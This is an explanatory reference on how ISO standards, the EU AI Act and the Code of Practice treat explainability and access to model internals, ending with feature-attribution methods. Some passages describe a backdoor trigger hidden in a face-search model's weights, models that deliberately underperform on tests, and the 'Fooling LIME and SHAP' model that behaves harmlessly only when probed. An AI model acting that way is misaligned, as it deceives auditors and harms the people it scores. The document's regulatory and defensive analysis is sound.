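*Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, points out that the controls on a system's life cycle set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined. The AI Act's Annex IV prescribes what a technical file must contain, whereas control A.6.2.7 lets the vendor determine what each reader needs. None of the four controls requires a description of the rule that a network learned in training.

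The guidance on validation goes further than the AI Act in one respect. Article 13 of the Act concerns whether deployers can interpret a system's output. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the evaluation criteria can also include whether people who "are subject to decisions" based on the outputs, such as the applicant who scored 41, can adequately interpret those outputs. To check this, the vendor could show rejected applicants a score with its accompanying text and ask them what it means. But an organisation can adapt the guidance in Annex B, and if it ignores the guidance, it does not have to explain why in its statement of applicability.

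The guidance on information for users comes closest to recommending an account of the model's workings, because it treats users' ability to understand "how the system works" as critical. Almost all of the information on its long list of suggestions concerns the system's purpose, performance, limits and proper use. A short description of the tool's two stages would probably be enough for a recruiter.

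### Where explainability appears

Explainability does not appear in the standard's main requirements (clauses 4 to 10) or in any of the 38 controls. Outside the introduction, it appears in these places:

| Place in the standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| B.5.4 | Transparency and explainability as an area to consider when assessing effects on individuals |
| B.7.2 | The ability to explain how data determine an output, "if the system requires transparency and explainability" |
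| B.9.3 | Explainability as one possible objective for responsible use |
| C.2.11 | Transparency and explainability as a possible objective of the organisation |
| C.3.2 | Lack of transparency and explainability as a possible source of risk |

Annex C is purely informative, and an organisation may choose objectives that are not in it.

Once an organisation chooses explainability as an objective, it must make the objective measurable if practicable, monitor progress, and decide who is responsible and how to evaluate the results. If the vendor's objective is that recruiters can correctly name the main cause of a score in nine cases out of ten, it needs a way to establish the true causes so that it can check the recruiters' answers. A competitor with no explainability objective has no such target to meet, so a vendor that wants an easy audit has a reason to keep its objectives modest.

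### Could a company get a certificate without being able to explain any output?

A vendor of CV-scoring software could probably be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without being able to explain the software's outputs, if explaining an output means identifying what produced it. The vendor could record in its risk assessment that nobody knows why a particular CV receives a particular score. It could treat that risk by testing for discrimination, giving recruiters a guide to the scale, and warning them not to infer reasons from a score. A manager could accept the remaining risk. To refuse certification, the certification body, for which ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, would have to find a requirement that the vendor had failed, and no requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 is specifically about explaining outputs.

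The claim is less convincing if "unable to explain" also means that the vendor can't tell customers what its scores measure. Users need that information, so the vendor would struggle to justify leaving it out.

Laws outside the standard could also change the answer. An organisation's AI policy must include a commitment to meet the requirements that apply to it. If the logistics firm sought a certificate for its own use of the tool, those requirements would include the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions. An auditor could reasonably ask how the firm would answer the applicant's request for an explanation, and it would count against the firm if it couldn't give one. This is less of a problem for the vendor, because the duty usually falls on its customer.

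The rules on corrective action come closest to requiring an explanation. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, including one of its own, it has to determine the causes and consider how to prevent a repeat. Suppose the vendor had a rule that a career gap spent caring for someone must not lower a score. The fourteen-point drop in its tests would breach that rule, so the vendor would have to look for the cause. It might find that the recruiters whose ratings it used for training had marked carers down. The vendor could discover this and plan a repair without tracing a computation through the network.

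So a vendor can hold the certificate whether it understands its model well or very little. A customer who wants to know how well the vendor understands the model should ask for the test reports and the statement of applicability. The standard provides for sharing the list of necessary controls with interested parties "as appropriate", so the vendor has some room to refuse.

### Two ISO definitions of explainability

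ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 has similar wording.

A newer definition appears in ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC TS 6254. It defines explainability as a property that enables a given audience to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". As a technical specification, the document provides guidance, and it is partly meant to help organisations comply with regulations.

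The older definition concerns what the system expresses, so a tool that highlighted the phrases behind a score would satisfy it if the highlights were correct. The newer definition, in TS 6254, concerns what an audience can understand, including what people learn by studying the system themselves. The vendor's experiment with altered CVs would therefore count, even though the tool itself produced no explanation. Because the newer definition refers to "a given human audience", the same tool can be explainable to an engineer but not to a recruiter.

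TS 6254 does not distinguish explainability from interpretability, which makes it awkward to combine with NIST's framework.

TS 6254 uses "reasons" broadly, to cover both rationales and justifications. For a single decision, a rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected it.

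For the rejected applicant, "The tool marked you down for the word 'supervisor'" is a rationale. "The job needs more management experience than you have" could be a justification, and the logistics firm could call it an explanation under TS 6254. But the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. A company that uses TS 6254 to prepare its answers under the GDPR should therefore send rationales, because sending a justification may satisfy ISO's definition but still break the law.

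TS 6254 also allows explanations for end users to prioritize comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A letter to the applicant could therefore leave out the computation, but it should not give her a false cause just because the true one is hard to describe.

### The methods in TS 6254

TS 6254 groups technical approaches to explainability into four families. The examples in the last column apply them to the CV-screening tool:

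| Family | Methods it includes | What the vendor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis, fine-grained evaluation, specially designed datasets, ablation | Compare the errors on scanned CVs with those on typed ones |
| Post hoc methods | Local explanations of one output, global explanations of the whole model | Estimate how much each phrase contributed to the 41 |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models, models with explicit knowledge | Replace the scoring network with a short points formula |
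| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Multi-step processing, richer outputs, generated rationales | Have the tool list each applicant's skills first, and score only the list |

The first family is surprising because error analysis is ordinary testing. An engineer collects the cases that a model got wrong and looks for a pattern. ISO can count this as an explainability method because it defines behaviour broadly enough to include a statistical property of all the system's decisions. "The tool scores scanned CVs badly because the scanning software garbles dates" is a reason for behaviour in that sense. A vendor could therefore do explainability work under TS 6254 with behavioural evidence alone, but under NIST's definition it would still need a representation of the system's mechanisms. Error analysis also doesn't explain why the applicant scored 41.

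TS 6254 uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well an explanation matches a system's decisions. A high figure can mislead, as the small network described at the start of this reference shows. The network scores applicants 1 if they have a degree or ten years' experience but not both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone explains this by saying that applicants score 1 if they have at least one of the two qualifications. That explanation is right for three of the four kinds of applicant. If only 2% of real applicants had both qualifications, it would correctly predict 98% of scores. But it would be wrong about every applicant with both, who would have the best reason to complain about their score.

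TS 6254 has no heading for circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, and it does not define "circuit" or "mechanistic interpretability". Its definitions would still cover such work. A post hoc explanation is one built by analysing a model after training, which includes a description of a circuit. Ablation, which usually means removing part of a system to see what changes, is also one of the main tools of circuit research. Holding *h*₂ at zero in the small network was an ablation. So a developer could present a circuit analysis as a method compatible with TS 6254, but could not cite the contents list as evidence that ISO recognises circuit analysis as an established technique.

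### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

TS 6254 has separate terms for two things people call a "black box." A closed box is a system or model from which people can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system or model that doesn't contain its decision process in an intelligible form. ISO notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone with access to all of them.

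| Model | Closed? | Opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| The language model, which the vendor reaches over the internet | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor's own scoring network, which it can inspect | No | Yes |
| A short points formula that a supplier keeps on its own server | Yes | No |
| The same formula printed in the manual | No | No |

If the language model's developer gave the vendor the model's weights, the vendor could run new experiments on the activations but would still not know why the model treats caring differently from travel. Access to the formula on the supplier's server, by contrast, would solve the whole problem. An organisation that writes "black box" in its risk assessment should specify whether it means lack of access or opacity, because lack of access calls for a better contract, while opacity calls for research or a simpler model.

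In ISO's vocabulary, transparency is a separate concept, meaning that appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of that information, which organisations can use to decide what to disclose and to whom. A vendor that tells its customers it does not know what rule the network learned is being transparent, but it has not made the tool more explainable.

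### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption under the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard as well as an international one. According to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023), CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a certificate to "EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026", which could easily mislead a buyer.

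That label alone does not make it a harmonised standard. The EU must also cite it in its Official Journal. Even then, the presumption of compliance applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. Harmonised standards usually include an annex that matches their clauses to the articles of the law. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has the same four annexes as the international text, and none of them matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act.

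Citing ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal would not be a good solution, because the standard and the Act cover different things. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for each high-risk system, while a certificate attests to how an organisation works. The standard concerns risks that "aid or prevent achieving" the organisation's "AI objectives", although the assessment must also consider consequences for other people. The Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the organisation's objectives are. A vendor can also use its statement of applicability to leave out a control on technical documentation, but that doesn't exempt it from the documentation that Article 11 requires.

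The certificate can still save a provider work. If the provider already dates its test reports, records its design choices and monitors its suppliers, it will find much of the Act's technical file easier to assemble. It still has to check the file against Annex IV, because an auditor of the management system will not necessarily have done so.

### The European standards written for the Act

CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC are preparing the standards that could give the presumption. A joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. Two of its projects bear most directly on understanding a model. ("prEN" marks the draft of a European standard.)

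| Draft | Subject | Related part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Article 17 | The standards bodies published the finished standard in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Not published as of October 2026 |

The quality-management standard is closer to ISO/IEC 42001, but its purpose is compliance with the Act. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures, including for design control, testing (before, during and after development), data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The article makes the provider responsible for examining its system, while Articles 9 to 15 set out what the system must achieve.

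The European Commission reviews harmonised standards after the standards bodies have developed them, as it told the European Ombudsman. Even a cited standard on quality management would not establish that recruiters can interpret the CV-screening tool's scores, because that is a separate requirement under Articles 13 and 14.

The draft on transparency and oversight therefore matters more here. It could settle whether a guide to the score scale is enough for recruiters to "correctly interpret" a 41, or whether the vendor must also show them what lowered the score. If the final standard required only the guide, and the EU cited it, most providers would probably provide nothing more. If it required an explanation of individual scores, many would have to redesign their products or, since the standard is voluntary, show compliance in another way. Logging is unlikely to help much with explanation,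 because a log can show when the tool gave the applicant 41 and which version of the model it used, but needn't include the reason.

High-risk duties for tools like this one begin in December 2027, so the drafters still have time to finish the standard. Providers have less time, because they can't design and test for it until they know what it requires.

### Who writes the standards, and the Ombudsman's request

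If a technical committee decides in practice what "sufficiently transparent" means, its membership matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Technical standards need engineers who know the products, and many of those engineers work for the companies that sell them. But these companies benefit if a standard requires a user guide instead of an explanation of each output.

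In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the European Ombudsman, the organisation objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent, that the committee's minutes are not public, and that large technology companies dominate the committee. In a letter that January, the European Commission (2025) had written that it is not responsible for the content of the standards and can only review them once drafted and decide whether to endorse them.

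The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews finished standards substantively, and is working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

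The request comes too late to open up the drafting of the quality-management standard, but it could still affect the one on transparency and human oversight. The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act on suggestions, and the Commission would have to persuade private organisations to change their procedures. If JTC 21 published its minutes, a provider could see whether the drafters had considered requiring explanations of individual outputs, and why they had accepted or rejected it. That would be useful when an authority later asks what "correctly interpret" was supposed to mean.

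## What evidence do assessors accept, and when may they look inside a model?

The vendor of the CV-screening tool will assess its own product. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, do the conformity assessment without a notified body. Outsiders examine the evidence only if an authority later requests it. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

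General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment, but the Commission can evaluate them itself and has the Act's strongest powers to look inside them.

### When the provider is its own assessor

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* sets out three checks for self-assessment. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation.

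None of the three checks requires new tests. The vendor wants to sell the tool, and its own staff decide whether a two-stage description is enough to explain the tool's "general logic". The last check is probably the hardest to pass by interpreting things generously, because it compares the file with what people did. For example, if the file reports a test on 2,000 CVs but the logs contain only 1,400, either the file or the logs must be wrong.

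The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and replacing the language model could well be one. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The Commission can move recruitment and the other self-assessed uses to notified bodies without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

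### The notified body's order of access

Another company might sell software that searches a railway station's camera footage for a particular face. The company can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has adopted them, common specifications. If no such standards or specifications exist, or the company has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the software. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

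The notified body examines the company's quality management system and the software's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it access to more evidence in stages:

1. It reads the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It can require further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
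3. It can examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", if it needs to and if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

Here, unlike in Annex IV, "parameters" almost certainly includes the weights, because the phrase describes part of a trained model.

A hidden trigger could justify the third stage. Suppose someone has tampered with the face-search software to make it ignore anyone whose glasses carry a particular pattern of twenty black or white squares. There are 2²⁰ such patterns, or about a million, so a notified body that tried 10,000 would cover about 1%. It might find the trigger in the training data if the attacker had planted photographs there, but not if the attacker had altered the weights directly. In that case, the notified body would have a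 good argument that documents and tests can't settle whether the software is secure, but it would still need a method for finding the trigger in the weights.

A notified body could get mechanistic evidence about a model without holding its weights. Annex VII does not limit "further evidence" to test results, so at the second stage the body could ask the company to switch off part of the network, rerun a set of images and report what changed. A body that did obtain the weights might use them only to run more tests on its own computers, which would yield more behavioural evidence.

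The company can also volunteer such an analysis in its technical documentation. The notified body would have to judge whether the analysis was relevant and sound, and Annex VII gives no criteria for that. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, might provide some. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German technology organisation that sells related services, describes the draft. As of February, the standard was due to list the types of evidence required for each of the Act's requirements and give guidance on how deeply notified bodies should audit and how they should take samples. If the list mentioned only documents and tests, providers could still submit mechanistic evidence, but few would have much reason to pay for it.

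A notified body keeps its access after it issues a certificate. It periodically audits the quality management system, may visit the premises where the company designs and tests its software, and can run additional tests. It must also assess any change that could affect compliance. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the system failed the requirement on training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

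### Regulated products

AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that medical device law already prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. The notified body has the same staged access to data, tests and parameters. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, added an assessment of the provider's quality management system to this route.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only when it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The amendments clarify that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to choose a third-party assessment.

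### What a national authority can demand after sale

Once the high-risk rules apply, the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces them, can check the provider's self-assessment. For a bank's credit-scoring system, that authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and data sets, as far as their tasks require.

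Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must also have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". The word "or" makes this condition easier to meet than the one for notified bodies, which requires other means to be both exhausted and insufficient. If its best test gave no clear answer, an authority could ask for the code without first trying every weaker test.

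The source code might not help much, because programmers write the code but training produces the weights. The vendor could probably run its scoring network with a few hundred lines of code, and an inspector could read all of them without learning why gaps for caring lower scores by fourteen points.

Article 74 does not mention weights or parameters, but Annex VII does, so a provider could argue that lawmakers deliberately kept them from market surveillance authorities. However, Article 74 preserves the authorities' general powers under the EU's market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Those powers include demanding data and technical information about a product, obtaining access to embedded software where necessary, and reverse-engineering samples. An authority would have a reasonable case for using these powers to obtain the weights of the vendor's scoring network, though the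 provider could answer that weights are as sensitive as source code, which has its own specific rule, and that authorities must be as careful with them.

The applicant cannot use any of these powers herself. An equality body might be able to help her, because the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. If the vendor's file records the fourteen-point drop, the equality body could use that record as evidence of discrimination without examining the network.

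### When the provider does not hold the weights

The vendor can hand over its own scoring network, but not the weights of the language model.

Article 25(4) partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information, "technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added fines for breaching this duty. The vendor could use the agreement to have the developer run experiments on the language model on request. But the vendor has little bargaining power against a large developer, and the assistance only has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That wording currently gives the vendor a much stronger claim to test results and notice of model changes than to an analysis of the model's circuits.

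Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying general-purpose model if it can't finish an investigation without that information. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get it.

Different rules would apply if the language model's developer sold its own CV-screening tool. Since July, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and the new Article 75a also lets it order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". These orders are not subject to the last-resort conditions that apply to source code.

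The order to explain is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to tell a regulator how its model works, but a company can explain only what it knows. A developer that had never found out why its tool penalised caring could truthfully answer that it did not know, though the AI Office might then ask what it had done to find out. If the developer guessed confidently instead, it would risk a fine for misleading information.

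### What the Commission can demand from model developers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can begin its review of a general-purpose model by requesting the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that has already analysed its model's internals could therefore have to hand over the results if the Commission showed that it needed them.

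The next step is to evaluate the model itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can do this to assess the developer's compliance when the information the developer supplied is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, without having to show that the information was insufficient. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

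Article 92 does not mention model weights, but the rules for applying it do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists weights, internal access, the hosting infrastructure, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" among the kinds of access the Commission can request. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

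Mechanistic experiments require inspecting and modifying a model's state. In the small network from the beginning, reading *h*₁ and *h*₂ for one applicant would be inspection, and holding *h*₂ at zero would be modification. An API that returns only finished text allows neither. The rules do not define "system state", but the phrase is hard to read as excluding activations.

The Commission's access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. This is a proportionality test, and it does not require the Commission to try other forms of access before asking for weights. The Commission might need only API access to check a claim that a model refuses to help with weapons, but it could reasonably ask for activations at the outset to check a claim that a model did not deliberately underperform on a test.

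It can also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions they asked and might train the next version of the model to answer them.

These powers are much broader than a national authority's powers over the vendor, even though the vendor's network produces the score that led to the applicant missing out on an interview. The difference makes sense for systemic risks, since thousands of products may be built on one language model. But an Article 92 evaluation has to concern the model developer's own compliance or systemic risk, so the Commission can't use it simply to find out why one CV-screening tool gives carers lower scores.

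The Commission may struggle to use the access it can demand. Christoph (2026) wrote in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the unit supervising the most capable models is small and that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended expanding supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030.

Independent experts can evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, but the Commission has to check their ties to developers, including shared ownership and contracts from at least the previous twelve months. People who can study a large model's internals have often worked for or with the few companies that build such models. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, and the developer can object to an appointment.

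If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. It can submit technical documentation, source code or any other information as evidence, subject to rules on format, length and language. A developer accused of releasing a model with a dangerous tendency could file an analysis of the model's activations in its defence, and the Commission would have to decide how much weight to give it.

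### Access for evaluators under the Code of Practice

Signatories to the Code of Practice have agreed to give the teams that evaluate a model access to it without waiting for the Commission. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires "adequate access", which includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as well as the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

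Logits are the raw scores that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Software converts them into probabilities. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can begin in only two ways, with a refusal that has a logit of 5 or with a helpful answer that has a logit of 2. The probability of the helpful answer is

e² / (e² + e⁵) ≈ 0.047

An evaluator who saw only the text and tried the request twenty times would have about a 38% chance of getting only refusals (0.953²⁰ ≈ 0.38). An evaluator with the logits would see the 4.7% risk at once. Samwald and colleagues class logits as raw model output, so they are best treated as unusually detailed behavioural evidence. Activations and gradients come from the computation itself and can support mechanistic evidence.

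"As appropriate" leaves room for disagreement. A team running a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't need activations, but a team investigating whether a model hides its abilities might, and a developer that refused to provide them would find it harder to call the access adequate. Developers must also consider whether deeper access makes the model more likely to be stolen, and protect against that. They could do so by having evaluators work on the developer's own computers, so the security risk is a better reason to supervise access than to refuse it.

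Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to independent external evaluators. Signatories must use them unless the new model is similarly safe to an earlier one or a genuine search, such as a call published for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission.

The time evaluators are given matters almost as much as their access. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. That may be enough to run existing tests, but a team developing a new way to read one model's activations could easily run out of time before getting a result. The Code states that novel methods may need different amounts of time, so an evaluator can ask for more.

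The Code's qualifications for evaluators cover expertise in the risk, such as biology or hacking, and experience conducting evaluations, so a team can satisfy the Code without a specialist in mechanistic interpretability. Both appendices permit mechanistic evidence throughout, but a developer does not breach them merely by never producing any.

### What counts as evidence in an ISO audit

An auditor certifying the vendor under ISO/IEC 42001 looks for evidence that the vendor follows the standard and its own procedures. ISO 19011, the general guideline on auditing management systems, counts records, statements of fact and other information as audit evidence if they are verifiable and relevant to the audit criteria. A signed test report can qualify, as can an engineer's account of how the team approves a new model, if the auditor can check it.

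Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets requirements for certification bodies, auditors gather this information by interviewing people, observing work and reviewing documents and records. They take samples, so an auditor might follow three model updates from proposal to release and not check the other twenty. This can show whether the vendor usually follows its approval process, but it provides little evidence of whether the tool treats carers fairly, unless one of the sampled records covers that.

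Mechanistic evidence can meet ISO's test if it is relevant to a requirement. Suppose the vendor's rules prohibit the scoring network from using information about an applicant's sex. If engineers altered that information inside the network and recalculated the scores, a record of the experiment would be relevant. The auditor could verify that the experiment took place and that a competent person reviewed it. Verifying that it supports the vendor's conclusion is harder and requires someone who understands the method.

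ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including that their auditors be competent in AI. That competence should help an audit team recognise a meaningless accuracy figure or an obviously unsuitable test.

An ISO auditor has no legal power to demand a model's weights. The vendor hires the certification body under a contract and can refuse to share evidence, but the auditor can then decline to recommend a certificate if that evidence was necessary.

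### NIST's framework and private audits

NIST's framework has no official certification scheme. Each organisation chooses its own evidence, and a customer that wants an independent check has to require one in the contract. A consultant can review a company against the framework, but a "NIST certificate" for it would have no official standing.

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so a contract that asks only for an "audit" doesn't specify how thorough it must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to distinguish them, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help customers and regulators, provided the auditor also stated which claims it had checked and what access it had.

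### Which evidence belongs to which route

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any assessor has yet relied on mechanistic evidence. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems do not need to have finished their technical documentation until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already send reports to the AI Office, but confidentiality rules protect those reports.

| Route | Evidence named in the rules | Kind of evidence | Who can get access to internals |
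|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, Annex VI | Quality management system, technical documentation with test reports | Documentary and behavioural | No outsider during the assessment |
| Notified body, Annex VII | The same, plus data sets, further evidence and tests, and the trained model | Documentary and behavioural, with mechanistic evidence possible | The notified body, as a last resort |
| National authority, Article 74 | Documentation, data sets, tests, source code | Documentary and behavioural | The authority, for source code under strict conditions and for weights arguably under its general powers |
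| AI Office, for developers' own AI systems, Article 75a | The same, plus access and explanations | Any | The AI Office, by order |
| Commission, for general-purpose models, Articles 91 and 92 | Documentation, further information, access to the model, including weights and system state | Any | The Commission and its appointed experts, where appropriate to the evaluation |
| Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Evaluation results, chains of thought, logits, activations, gradients | Mostly behavioural, with mechanistic evidence possible | Internal and external evaluators, "as appropriate" |
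| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Records, statements of fact and other verifiable information | Mostly documentary | Nobody by right, though the auditor can withhold a recommendation |
| NIST framework | Whatever records the organisation keeps | Any | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |

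## Can explanations of individual outputs meet the requirements?

A bank or employer has four main ways to explain why a system gave someone a particular score. It can divide the score among the inputs, find a change to the inputs that would have altered the result, or replace the model with one simple enough to read. If the system is a language model, the bank or employer can also quote the model's written reasoning.

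### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. Many attribution tools use a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In attribution, the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for one person and a reference score.

Suppose a bank's model gives a typical applicant 600 points and one borrower 470. She differs from the typical applicant in three ways: a lower income, a missed payment and a new bank account. The bank runs the model on every mixture of her values and the typical ones:

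| Values taken from the borrower | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Income | 570 |
| Missed payment | 540 |
| New account | 590 |
| Income and missed payment | 480 |
| Income and new account | 560 |
| Missed payment and new account | 530 |
| All three | 470 |

A missed payment costs 60 points at a typical income but 90 at a low one, so there is no single obvious figure for what it cost her. Shapley's solution is to switch the inputs from typical to actual one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each. With *n* inputs in total, the share of input *i* is

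φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have the borrower's values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. For income, the calculation is

⅓(570 − 600) + ⅙(480 − 540) + ⅙(560 − 590) + ⅓(470 − 530) = −45

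The missed payment gets −75 and the new account −10. The three shares add up to −130, the whole gap between 600 and 470. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies certain reasonable conditions, such as giving zero to an input that never changes the score.

A typical income would have raised the borrower's score by 60 points, to 530, not by 45 points as the −45 might suggest. The figure of 45 is lower because it averages in the effect of income on people who have never missed a payment, and she has missed at least one.

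Calculating exact Shapley values for three inputs takes eight runs of the model, one for each combination of inputs, and each further input doubles that number. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It replaces the "missing" inputs with values from other people in a reference data set. Some models, such as decision trees, allow faster exact methods.

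*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, such as a CV with random words deleted, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's slopes as the explanation.

### Why attributions disagree

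The small network from the beginning, which penalises overqualified applicants, is enough to show how far correct attributions can diverge. It gives 1 to an applicant with either a degree or long experience, and 0 to an applicant with both. These are four ways to explain that 0:

| Method | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has only a degree | 0 | −1 |
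| Linear fit as in LIME, all four kinds of applicant weighted equally | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit as in LIME, no weight on the applicant with neither | −1 | −1 |

All of these rows are correct. They differ because the Shapley values depend on the choice of reference applicant and the linear fit depends on the choice of neighbourhood, and the model doesn't determine either one. A vendor that reports a SHAP value without its reference has given an incomplete explanation.

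Krishna, Han and colleagues found the same problem on real data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this at work. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between the results, and tended to use a favourite method.

The first row has a worse problem, because a model that gave every applicant 0 would also get Shapley values of 0 and 0. A degree makes no difference in that model, but removing the degree in the small network raises the score from 0 to 1. Nobody could use the attributions to tell the two models apart. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, SHAP and similar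 methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when an input changes. An attribution may still be useful, but it can't guarantee a correct prediction by itself. The paper suggests querying the model directly with the changes of interest instead.

A provider can also produce false attributions on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools query the model with artificial mixtures of inputs, many of which look nothing like a real person's data. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these mixtures and built a model that discriminated against real people but applied a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged an input. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. A logistics firm that relied on a vendor's built-in explanation feature would be unlikely to notice. It would have a better chance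 if it altered real CVs in realistic ways and compared the scores, because the detector could not easily distinguish those CVs from ordinary applications.

### Finding the smallest change that would have mattered

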